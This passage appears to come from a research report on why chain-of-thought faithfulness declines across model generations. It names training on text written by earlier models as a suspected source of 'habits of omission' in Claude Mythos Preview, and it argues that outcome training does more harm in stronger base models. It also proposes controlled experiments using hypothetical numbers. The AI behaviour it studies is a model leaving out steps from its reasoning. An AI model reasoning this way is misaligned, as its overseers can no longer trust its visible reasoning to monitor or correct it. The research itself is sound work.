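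The remaining candidate is training text written by earlier models. The lifecycle study found that such text can raise controllability, and Anthropic suspects that it passed on habits of omission to Claude Mythos Preview. Companies differ in how much of this text they use. Microsoft AI (2026) excluded synthetic text from the pretraining of its MAI-Thinking-1 model and tried to remove AI-written material from the data it collected. This makes the model a useful comparison, but it differs from other companies' models in many other ways. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one with such text and one without, and then give both the same outcome training.

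These causes can also change the effect of outcome training, so it may be wrong to attribute a separate share of the loss of faithfulness to each. If a stronger base model can solve a problem without writing out the steps a weaker one needs, the same reward does less to keep those steps in its reasoning. An amount of outcome training that was harmless in one generation could then reduce faithfulness in the next.

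A developer could test this by giving copies of a weaker and a stronger base model the same outcome training and measuring their faithfulness at the same checkpoints. Suppose faithfulness falls by 0.02 in the weaker model and 0.12 in the stronger one. Outcome training would have contributed to both losses, but no single limit on how much a model can take would apply to both.
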